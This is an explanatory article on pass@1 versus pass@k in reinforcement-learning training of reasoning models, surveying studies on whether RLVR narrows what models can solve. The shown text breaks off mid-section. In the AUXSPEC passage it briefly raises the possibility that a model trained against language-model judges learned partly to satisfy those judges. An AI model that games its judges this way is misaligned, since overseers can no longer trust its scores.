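# Single-attempt accuracy and multi-attempt coverage in training reasoning models

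## What do pass@1 and pass@k measure, and how can one change without the other?

Pass@1 and pass@k measure how well a language model solves problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics or programming exercises. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, both averaged over the same set of problems. Researchers use both to judge reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Training that raises pass@1 often leaves pass@k unchanged or lowers it, and training aimed at pass@k can lower pass@1.

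A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and randomly samples one according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same problem will therefore usually differ, and one may be right and the other wrong. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, so lowering it makes attempts more alike. A program can check each attempt by comparing its final answer with a stored one or by running tests on its code.

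Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, known as rollouts. The model tries each training problem several times, the checking program marks the attempts, and a weight update makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. A single correct attempt among failures therefore gets a high score, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model is the model before the training stage under study.

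### The success probability of a problem

Fix a model and a problem, and let p be the chance that one sample from the model solves that problem. If the model makes k independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the problems in a benchmark gives the two measures:

- pass@1 = the mean of p
- pass@k = the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k

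Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a model for writing programs, and a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. For three of the problems, the largest Codex model's chances of success in one attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, those chances rise to practically 1, about 0.85 and about 0.05. With 100 attempts, the chance of solving the hardest of the three is still only about 0.39.

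Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a given number of attempts. Pass@k is its expected value.

Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to come from samples. Making k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a very noisy answer. The estimator of Chen and colleagues, now standard, uses a larger sample. Draw n attempts at a problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

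1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from the ten, and 56 ways to pick five from the eight wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. It is tempting to plug the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the formula instead, which gives 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. Their own measurements used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

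*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples. Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is a polynomial of degree k in p, and by a theorem of Kolmogorov's, n yes-or-no trials allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree n or less.

### Why the spread of p matters

On any single problem, pass@k for a given k depends only on p, the probability that one attempt is correct, so raising p raises both pass@1 and pass@k. One can rise without the other only when they are averaged over multiple problems.

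If model A has p = 0.9 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest, and model B has p = 0.45 on every problem, both have a pass@1 of 0.45.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k of model A | Pass@k of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Model A gains almost nothing from a second attempt, because it nearly always solves some of the problems and never solves the others. Model B has some chance of solving every problem but solves none of them reliably.

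The general fact behind the table is that 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p. It climbs steeply when p is small and then flattens, so moving a problem from 0 to 0.1 adds far more to pass@k than moving one from 0.8 to 0.9. For a concave function, the average of the outputs is at most the output at the average (Jensen's inequality). Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, use this to bound pass@k from both sides:

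pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k.

A model reaches the ceiling when every problem has the same p, as with model B. It is at the floor when every p is either 0 or 1, because more attempts then add nothing. For k = 2, expanding the square shows that the shortfall from the ceiling equals the variance of p across problems. The same inequality explains why the plug-in estimate above is too low on average.

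Real models fall well short of the ceiling on coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its measured success rates on individual problems give a coverage of only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

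Suppose training turns model B into a model with p = 0.96 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 0.45 to 0.48, but pass@8 falls from 0.99 to 0.50. The model is now slightly better for someone who sees one answer per problem but much worse for someone who can check eight.

Training is rarely that extreme in practice, but smaller changes can still lower pass@k sharply when k is large. If p on some problem drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, that problem's contribution to pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to under 3%. Such problems can also determine how pass@k grows with k. On any single problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Yet *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that the average over problems improved much more slowly, with the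 negative logarithm of pass@k falling roughly as a power law, k^(−b). In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). A small fraction of problems with tiny success probabilities is therefore enough to give the average a power law, even though those problems barely affect pass@1.

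One model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@k at larger k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. A model that solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 has a pass@1 of 53%, while a model with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 has a pass@1 of 13%. At 20 attempts per problem, the second model reaches 84% and the first 67%.

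Sampling temperature can affect pass@1 and pass@k differently, even when the model's weights stay the same. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Which kinds of diversity can raise coverage

Researchers often describe a model with low pass@k as lacking diversity. Diversity can mean that attempts differ in wording, reasoning, or final answer, and these differences are not equally useful.

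When a model's usual answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, coverage requires some variety in its final answers. Ten attempts that all end in the same wrong number score zero, however differently they are worded. Variety in the reasoning helps if it leads some attempts to the right answer that would otherwise have missed it. Variety in the final answers is not enough by itself, since ten different wrong numbers also score zero.

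*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests fairly directly whether more diverse attempts increase coverage. Its method draws a large pool of attempts and selects ten that are likely under the model and whose embeddings (numerical representations of their content) are far apart. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the most spread-out sets contained a correct solution for 91.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% for ordinary sampling at its best. The share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68% to 50%. The selection therefore made the attempts much more diverse without increasing coverage. Ordinary sampling already exceeded 92%, which left little room for a gain, but the paper also found that its embeddings separated correct from incorrect reasoning only weakly, a problem that would remain on a harder benchmark.

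Differences in method are a more promising way to raise pass@k. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, distinguish surface-level diversity, such as wording, notation and layout, from approach-level diversity, which means using different mathematical tools, setting the problem up differently, or viewing it differently, say through coordinates rather than classical geometry. They took problems that can be solved in several ways, wrote a plan for each approach, and had models follow the plans. They then compared sets of four solutions that all followed one plan with sets that followed four different plans. The average quality of a single solution was the same by construction. Using four plans instead of one raised pass@4 from 52.3% to 61.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 67.2% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-3B.

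The reason is again concavity, this time within a single problem. Suppose one plan works with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. If two attempts share a randomly chosen plan, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.66, the average of 0.96 and 0.36. If each plan is tried once, the probability is 0.84. Independent sampling, which picks a plan at random for each attempt, gives 0.75. In all three cases, the average success rate of a single attempt is 0.5.

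A model benefits from an alternative approach only if it can carry that approach out. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one model to write three solutions using different approaches, and a control model to write one approach in three formats. The first model beat the control by 11.7 percentage points on problems where it could carry out the alternatives. On 30 problems where it could not, the gain was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero. The number of approaches a model uses also doesn't measure its coverage. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-3B used fewer distinct approaches per 16 correct solutions (1.79, down from 2.30), but its pass@32 on a separate olympiad benchmark rose from 60.3% to 64.4%.

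A training set can contain many solution methods overall but show only one for each problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that coverage falls sharply in this case as fine-tuning continues, but stays nearly stable when each problem comes with several methods.

### When each measure matters

Pass@k measures what a system can achieve when a reliable checker picks out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that has seen the tests. Programming and formal proof often have such a checker, because one can run the tests or verify the proof by computer. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, *Large Language Monkeys* reports that an open model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

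Without such a checker, most of the gain can be lost. In Iyengar's data, many samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct cover 98% of the MATH problems, but taking the most common answer gets only about 43% right. Some of this loss is unavoidable when the checker is imperfect. Suppose a single attempt is correct with probability p, a checker accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits a random accepted attempt. Its success rate on a problem cannot exceed tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). With p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that ceiling is about 32%, while pass@k for the same problem approaches 100% as k grows.

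Pass@k is also useful during training. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct reasoning that the model samples. If p is 0.01 and the algorithm draws 16 rollouts, there is only about a 15% chance that at least one is correct, which is the problem's pass@16. The rest of the time, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, defends pass@k as a diagnostic of exploration but rejects it as a training objective.

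Pass@1 is the appropriate measure for a system that delivers one answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of code completion, where the user has typed half a line, has no tests, and doesn't want to read 100 suggestions. Barakat and colleagues add that pass@1 also matters when time and cost are limited, when no trustworthy checker exists, and when the first answer needs to be good even if retries are possible. Even *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which advocates training on pass@k, calls pass@1 the more important metric in practical applications.

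Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls pass@1 a measure of reliability and pass@k a measure of capability. These labels are useful, though "capability" is generous when a model may solve a problem only once in 64 attempts. In Verma's training runs, pass@1 rose by about two percentage points, while pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell by about three.

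### What "without hurting pass@1" means

The claim that a method raises pass@k without hurting pass@1 is ambiguous unless the baseline is specified. It can mean that pass@1 is no lower than in the base model, or no lower than after a standard RLVR run on the same data. The base model is usually easier to beat, since standard RLVR tends to raise pass@1 a good deal.

The choice of baseline can change whether a training method looks like an improvement. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with plain GRPO and with DQO, which also rewards solutions whose embeddings are far apart. On the olympiad benchmark, the base model had a pass@1 of 15.2% and a pass@32 of 60.3%. DQO reached 25.8% and 63.0%, averaged over three runs, and plain GRPO reached 28.4% and 65.1%. DQO therefore improved on the base model by both measures but did worse than plain GRPO on both.

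A claim that a method improves one metric without lowering the other therefore needs both comparisons, and Verma insists that the trained model and its baseline be evaluated with the same script, prompts, sampling settings and number of samples. Pass@k should also be compared against both the base model and a standard RLVR run. If standard RLVR has lowered pass@k below the base model's, a method can comfortably beat the RLVR run and still recover only part of the loss.

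## Does training for a correct first answer reduce what a model can solve in many attempts?

In most experiments on mathematics, training for a correct first answer reduces what a model can solve when the number of attempts is large enough. Results on other tasks are mixed, and one recent experiment found a large gain.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the dispute by comparing RLVR-trained models with their base models. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Another group had trained the RLVR versions with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from the easy GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.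 Yue, Chen and colleagues also tested programming, and mathematics problems with images, using starting models that had already learned to follow instructions.

At k = 1, the trained models scored higher than the base models. But the base models' pass@k rose faster with k and overtook the trained models' on every benchmark. This crossover usually came after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME24 results, scored almost 30 points above their base models on that benchmark at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased. Programming and image problems showed the same pattern.

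Yue and colleagues also did their own training run, which showed when coverage began to fall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 similar held-out problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
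| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely reduced coverage. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. The paper also compares six RL algorithms, using the 150-step checkpoint for GRPO. Their pass@256 on the held-out problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. A short run can therefore raise pass@1 a great deal with little or no loss of coverage.

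### Reweighting or new ability?

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Part of their evidence is the overlap between the problems the two models solve. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1, and more had a rate of exactly 0.

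They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the solutions the base model tends to write. This test used only two AIME24 problems with 16 responses each, so it is weak evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds a little independent support. It identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token and got right after RL training. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 random samples per problem. GSM8K is easy, though, so this result is little evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

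A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, and a lucky guess becomes more likely with more attempts. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, all with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so guessing doesn't explain the base model's coverage of these problems.

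The claim that the base model sets a limit is harder to establish than the crossover. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so "can solve" always means "can solve within some number of attempts". If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success probability could still be as high as about 0.3%. If training raised a problem's success probability from one in a million to one in ten, that would strictly speaking be reweighting, but it would be a new ability for anyone using the model.

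By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by the much larger and stronger DeepSeek-R1, had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

### Which problems are lost and which are gained?

Pass@k can stay nearly the same even when training changes many of the problems a model can solve, because newly solved problems offset lost ones in the average. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the two separately. They gave a trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did.

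The main test case in *The Invisible Leash* was ProRL, a method Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025 for keeping RLVR productive over long runs. ProRL adds several safeguards to GRPO, including a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model and periodic replacement of that copy with a newer one. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) summarise ProRL's main result, which is that prolonged training can find reasoning strategies the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling, especially in areas where the base model starts out weak. Four of ProRL's eight authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, which makes that paper's less favourable results more striking.

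Wu and colleagues tested the models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles, factual questions and programming. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 on the other tasks.

| Trained model | Solved by both models | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
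| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained. Even if training had no effect, chance would produce some gains and losses, in roughly equal numbers. Gaining 16 problems and losing 23 is therefore only weak evidence that training reduced coverage, but gaining 36 and losing 163 is far too uneven to be due to chance. The losses were still small, since each trained model could solve at least 93% of the problems its starting model could.

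Results on individual tasks support both sides of the dispute. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested, which fits the claim that ProRL finds new solutions. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems in one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

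ProRL also trailed its starting model on AIME24, where version 1 reached 83.3% with 8,192 attempts and the starting model reached 93.3%. This gap calls for some caution because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a probability above 99.9% of getting any given problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, a model whose wrong answers vary widely has an advantage that has little to do with reasoning.

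*The Invisible Leash* also compares two kinds of entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one outcome is certain. Token-level entropy is the entropy of the model's choice of the next token, averaged over all positions in the text. Answer-level entropy is the entropy of the final answers, here computed from 32 attempts at each problem.

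High token-level entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, does not guarantee varied final answers. In ProRL, average token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer-level entropy, which measures how varied the final answers are, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-32B, token-level entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer-level entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both kinds of entropy fell in the AceReason and Skywork models.

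However, the counts of lost problems are better evidence of lost coverage than lower answer-level entropy, which doesn't by itself show a loss. A model that is right more often will give the same answer more often, and ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% in the same test.

### Evidence against a general decline

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under one standard setup and reported no consistent loss of diversity. They compared pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, three small sets of competition problems. Three of the four models had been trained with RL, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The fourth, S1.1-7B, had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

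Most changes in pass@10 were positive. Hochlehnert and colleagues also say that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell, but their own results include counterexamples. The RL model DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points in pass@1 on AMC23 but lost 1.7 in pass@10. II-Thought, another RL model, gained 2.5 points in pass@1 on AIME24 but lost 3.6 in pass@10. Each loss is about the size of a single problem, so these results don't prove a real decline.

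In all five comparisons where an RL model gained more than two points in pass@1, the gain was smaller at k = 10. For example, DeepScaleR's lead over its base model on AIME24 shrank from 9.0 points to 0.2. For S1.1-7B, which was trained by imitation, the gain grew with k on two of the three benchmarks. The results count against a collapse in coverage within ten attempts, but the shrinking RL gains are consistent with the base models overtaking the RL models at tens or hundreds of attempts.

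Cheng and colleagues present a stronger challenge because they tested larger k and went beyond mathematics. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation, and questions about tables, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on it with GRPO.

On AIME24, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at k = 64, which reproduces the earlier finding. The larger base model did not catch up within the range tested. On Zebra Puzzles, which require working out who owns what from a list of clues, both trained models had higher pass@k than their base models. The smaller trained model's pass@k stopped rising at around k = 32, while the larger one's was still rising at the largest k tested.

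Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the base model had already learned. Qwen2.5 was trained on a great deal of mathematics before RL, and probably on few Zebra Puzzles. Their transfer experiments are consistent with this, since training on other subjects improved mathematics, while logic improved substantially only with training on logic. GURU's training set did include Zebra Puzzles made by the same generator as the test puzzles, so the result shows that RL can raise coverage on a kind of task included in training, but not that it improves reasoning more broadly.

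GURU-7B's coverage also changed direction during training. Up to about step 160, near the end of the first pass through the data, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. Token-level entropy also dropped quickly until about step 160, then levelled off. Measuring the model only at step 160 would therefore have shown a larger decline in coverage than measuring it at the end.

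Sampling settings account for some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues raised the trained model's pass@k at large k by raising the temperature or allowing more unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Reduced randomness in sampling therefore explains only part of the loss.

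### Tool use and formal specifications

Models that use tools can solve some problems in one long attempt that they can't solve in many short ones. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore define pass@(k,T) in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction with a tool. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

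In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs. For comparison, the same model was fine-tuned on expert solutions to those questions. The test had 100 problems of each type, with 64 attempts per problem and up to five searches per attempt.

| Problem type | Solved by starting model | Solved after RL | Solved after fine-tuning |
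|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the RL-trained model was slightly worse with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It caught up at about k = 4 and was four points ahead at k = 64. This is the reverse of the usual crossover, in which the RL-trained model leads with one attempt and falls behind as k grows.

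Zhai and colleagues describe the result as an expansion of what the model can do, but the evidence for that is weak. On these questions, the RL-trained model gained five problems and lost one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and fine-tuning is stronger, since the RL-trained model solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model missed and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. Pass@1 fell slightly, so the experiment doesn't show that training can improve first answers without reducing coverage.

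Much like Yue and colleagues, they argue that RL shifted probability towards search strategies the starting model already used, especially those that more often led to a correct answer. This shift can therefore raise or lower coverage, depending on which problems benefit.

The clearest gain comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*. They trained models to turn a programming problem written in ordinary English into a formal specification, a precise statement of what a correct program must do. The specifications are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A specification counts as correct if it compiles, gives the right results on test cases, and passes review by other language models.

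RL started from a version of Qwen3.8-27B that had already been fine-tuned on 19,492 examples. On 300 test problems, RL raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%. Within 256 attempts, the starting model solved 257 problems (85.7%) and the RL-trained model solved 289 (96.3%). The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model had solved. The trained model's pass@8 was 88.2%, already above the starting model's pass@256.

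The training reward helps explain why the model solved so many new problems. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for stages such as compiling and passing the tests, so the model could learn from problems it had not yet solved. A right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. During training, 37% of the groups of rollouts for writing specifications contained no fully correct answer, but partial credit still separated better attempts from worse ones in 88% of those groups.

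Language-model judges helped decide both the training reward and the test score, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy the judges. An expert review approved 90 of 100 accepted specifications. Verina, an outside benchmark, instead compares specifications with expert-written ones on test cases. RL raised pass@4 on Verina from 77.2% to 90.5%. Much of the improvement therefore seems genuine, although Verina doesn't test coverage at 256 attempts.

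### What separates the results

The measured effect depends on the number of attempts, k. Pass@10 misses most of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found, because they occur at larger k. The tool-using model shows a small loss at k = 1 but a small gain at k = 64. Very large k is also a problem, because lucky guesses begin to count.

Longer training doesn't affect coverage consistently. Yue and colleagues saw coverage on held-out problems fall throughout their run, while GURU-7B's coverage fell and then partly recovered. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows coverage and prolonged training can widen it, which fits the GURU-7B results but not those in *Ring-Zero*.

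During training, a model can also gain the ability to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable as training continued. Wu and colleagues found a similar shift in a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on olympiad problems. At step 30 it had gained 13 problems and lost 22, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61.

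The number of training steps may matter less than how often the model sees the same problems. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step, so it went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. GURU-7B went through its much larger collection three times. None of these experiments varied only the amount of repetition, so this explanation is plausible but not confirmed.

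GURU's results on AIME24 suggest that larger models are less likely to lose coverage. Wu and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1% of the problems their starting models could solve, compared with 6 to 7% for ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models. But these models also differ in their training, and the 32-billion-parameter models that Yue and colleagues tested still fell behind their base models, so size helps at most some of the time.

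A strong starting model also leaves fewer unsolved problems for training to make solvable. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) avoids this limit by testing models on mathematics problems that their base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. RL-trained models solved only a modest share of these problems in the same number of attempts. Models trained on a stronger model's long solutions solved many more, although their training differed in other ways too.

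The clearest gains are in two domains, Zebra Puzzles and Lean specifications, where the starting model had probably seen few examples and RL training included the same kind of task. Being outside mathematics isn't enough to produce gains. The second version of ProRL gained 39 problems outside mathematics but lost 113, out of 48 gained and 175 lost overall.

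## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning narrow a model's answers?

RLVR can reinforce only the attempts a model makes. A correct solution that the model often finds therefore gets more reinforcement than an equally correct one that it rarely finds, and the difference in their probabilities grows. This is the usual explanation for diversity collapse, in which a model's attempts concentrate on a few reasoning paths or answers. But on a single problem, this feedback raises the chance of a correct answer, so it can't by itself explain why a trained model stops solving some problems. Researchers' explanations differ mainly in how they account for that loss.

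### How an early lead grows

Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or by geometry. It succeeds by algebra in 30% of its rollouts and by geometry in 10%, and the other 60% are wrong. Out of ten rollouts, about three will be correct by algebra and one by geometry. The checking program checks only the final answer, so all four get the same score, and the weight update makes each of them a little more likely. Three of those four increases go to algebra, so in the next round algebra makes up a larger share of the correct rollouts and gets a larger share of the increases.

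A simplified model shows where this leads. Treat the two correct methods and the wrong answer as three options, give each a number called a logit, and let its probability be proportional to e raised to that number. Language models choose tokens in the same way. On average, an update raises the logit of a correct option with probability q by an amount proportional to q(1 − p), where p is the total probability of a correct attempt. The logarithm of the ratio between the two correct options then grows in proportion to (q₁ − q₂)(1 − p). The more common method pulls further ahead at every step, and the process slows down only when few wrong answers remain. Many small updates from the starting point above give roughly these probabilities:

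| Correct attempts in total | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 70% | 58% | 12% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% |

Geometry's probability rises slightly at first because the updates make wrong answers less likely. It then falls, even though every successful geometric attempt earned the full reward. These figures are based on the average update and contain no sampling noise, so drawing more rollouts per problem would not remove the effect.

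Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, analyse the same kind of simplified model and find that penalising wrong answers can also favour the answer that is already most likely. When an update lowers the probability of one wrong rollout, the freed probability goes disproportionately to whatever was already likely. If the most likely alternative is another wrong answer, that answer gains the most.

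A path that never appears in the rollouts gets no direct credit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how much learning one rare behaviour depends on its early appearances. When training went through 400 problems once each, one run in ten learned to use the behaviour regularly, compared with all ten when training went through the same problems eight times each. The number of rollout groups in which the behaviour led to a success predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts did.

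*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found the same bottleneck on hard training problems. The base model solved only 24% of them within 64 attempts, and a group of 16 rollouts would usually contain no success. Supplying derivations from a teacher model raised the success rate on the problems they covered from 12% to 59%, so the model could learn a solution once it had one, but it did not get better at neighbouring problems.

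A model can maximize the reward without concentrating on one correct path. RLVR often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. If training could find the exact optimum of reward minus penalty, it would multiply the base model's probability for each correct solution by e^(1/β), then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. Algebra would still be three times as common as geometry, and the success probability would rise on every problem the base model could sometimes solve. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that the ideal version of this objective sharpens a model only moderately, and attributes the more severe concentration partly to training with limited samples. Many training runs drop the penalty. Every mix of correct algebra and geometry solutions then earns the same reward, and the feedback determines which approach survives.

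### From lost paths to lost problems

In the algebra example, the success probability rose from 40% to 99%, so pass@k on that problem rose for every k despite the loss of geometry. That loss can do harm on other problems, because the same weights produce the answers to all of them. An approach that works on most training problems can spread to problems where a different approach works better.

Nguyen and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was initially more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. During RLVR, the models gradually stopped using code even on Minerva, and their performance dropped on the problems they had solved with code. The timing is consistent with the switch causing the drop, but the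 experiment doesn't prove it because no trained model was made to use code again.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Accuracy improved on problems where the base model already gave correct solutions a high probability, and tended to fall where correct solutions had started out improbable. They attribute the losses to prompt interference, in which an update that helps one problem hurts another, and found that the decline in pass@128 closely tracked their measure of this interference.

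*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found that the problems at risk were those the base model could solve only by repeated sampling. The study sorted 3,000 problems by how the base model behaved on them, and trained the model with GRPO from three random seeds.

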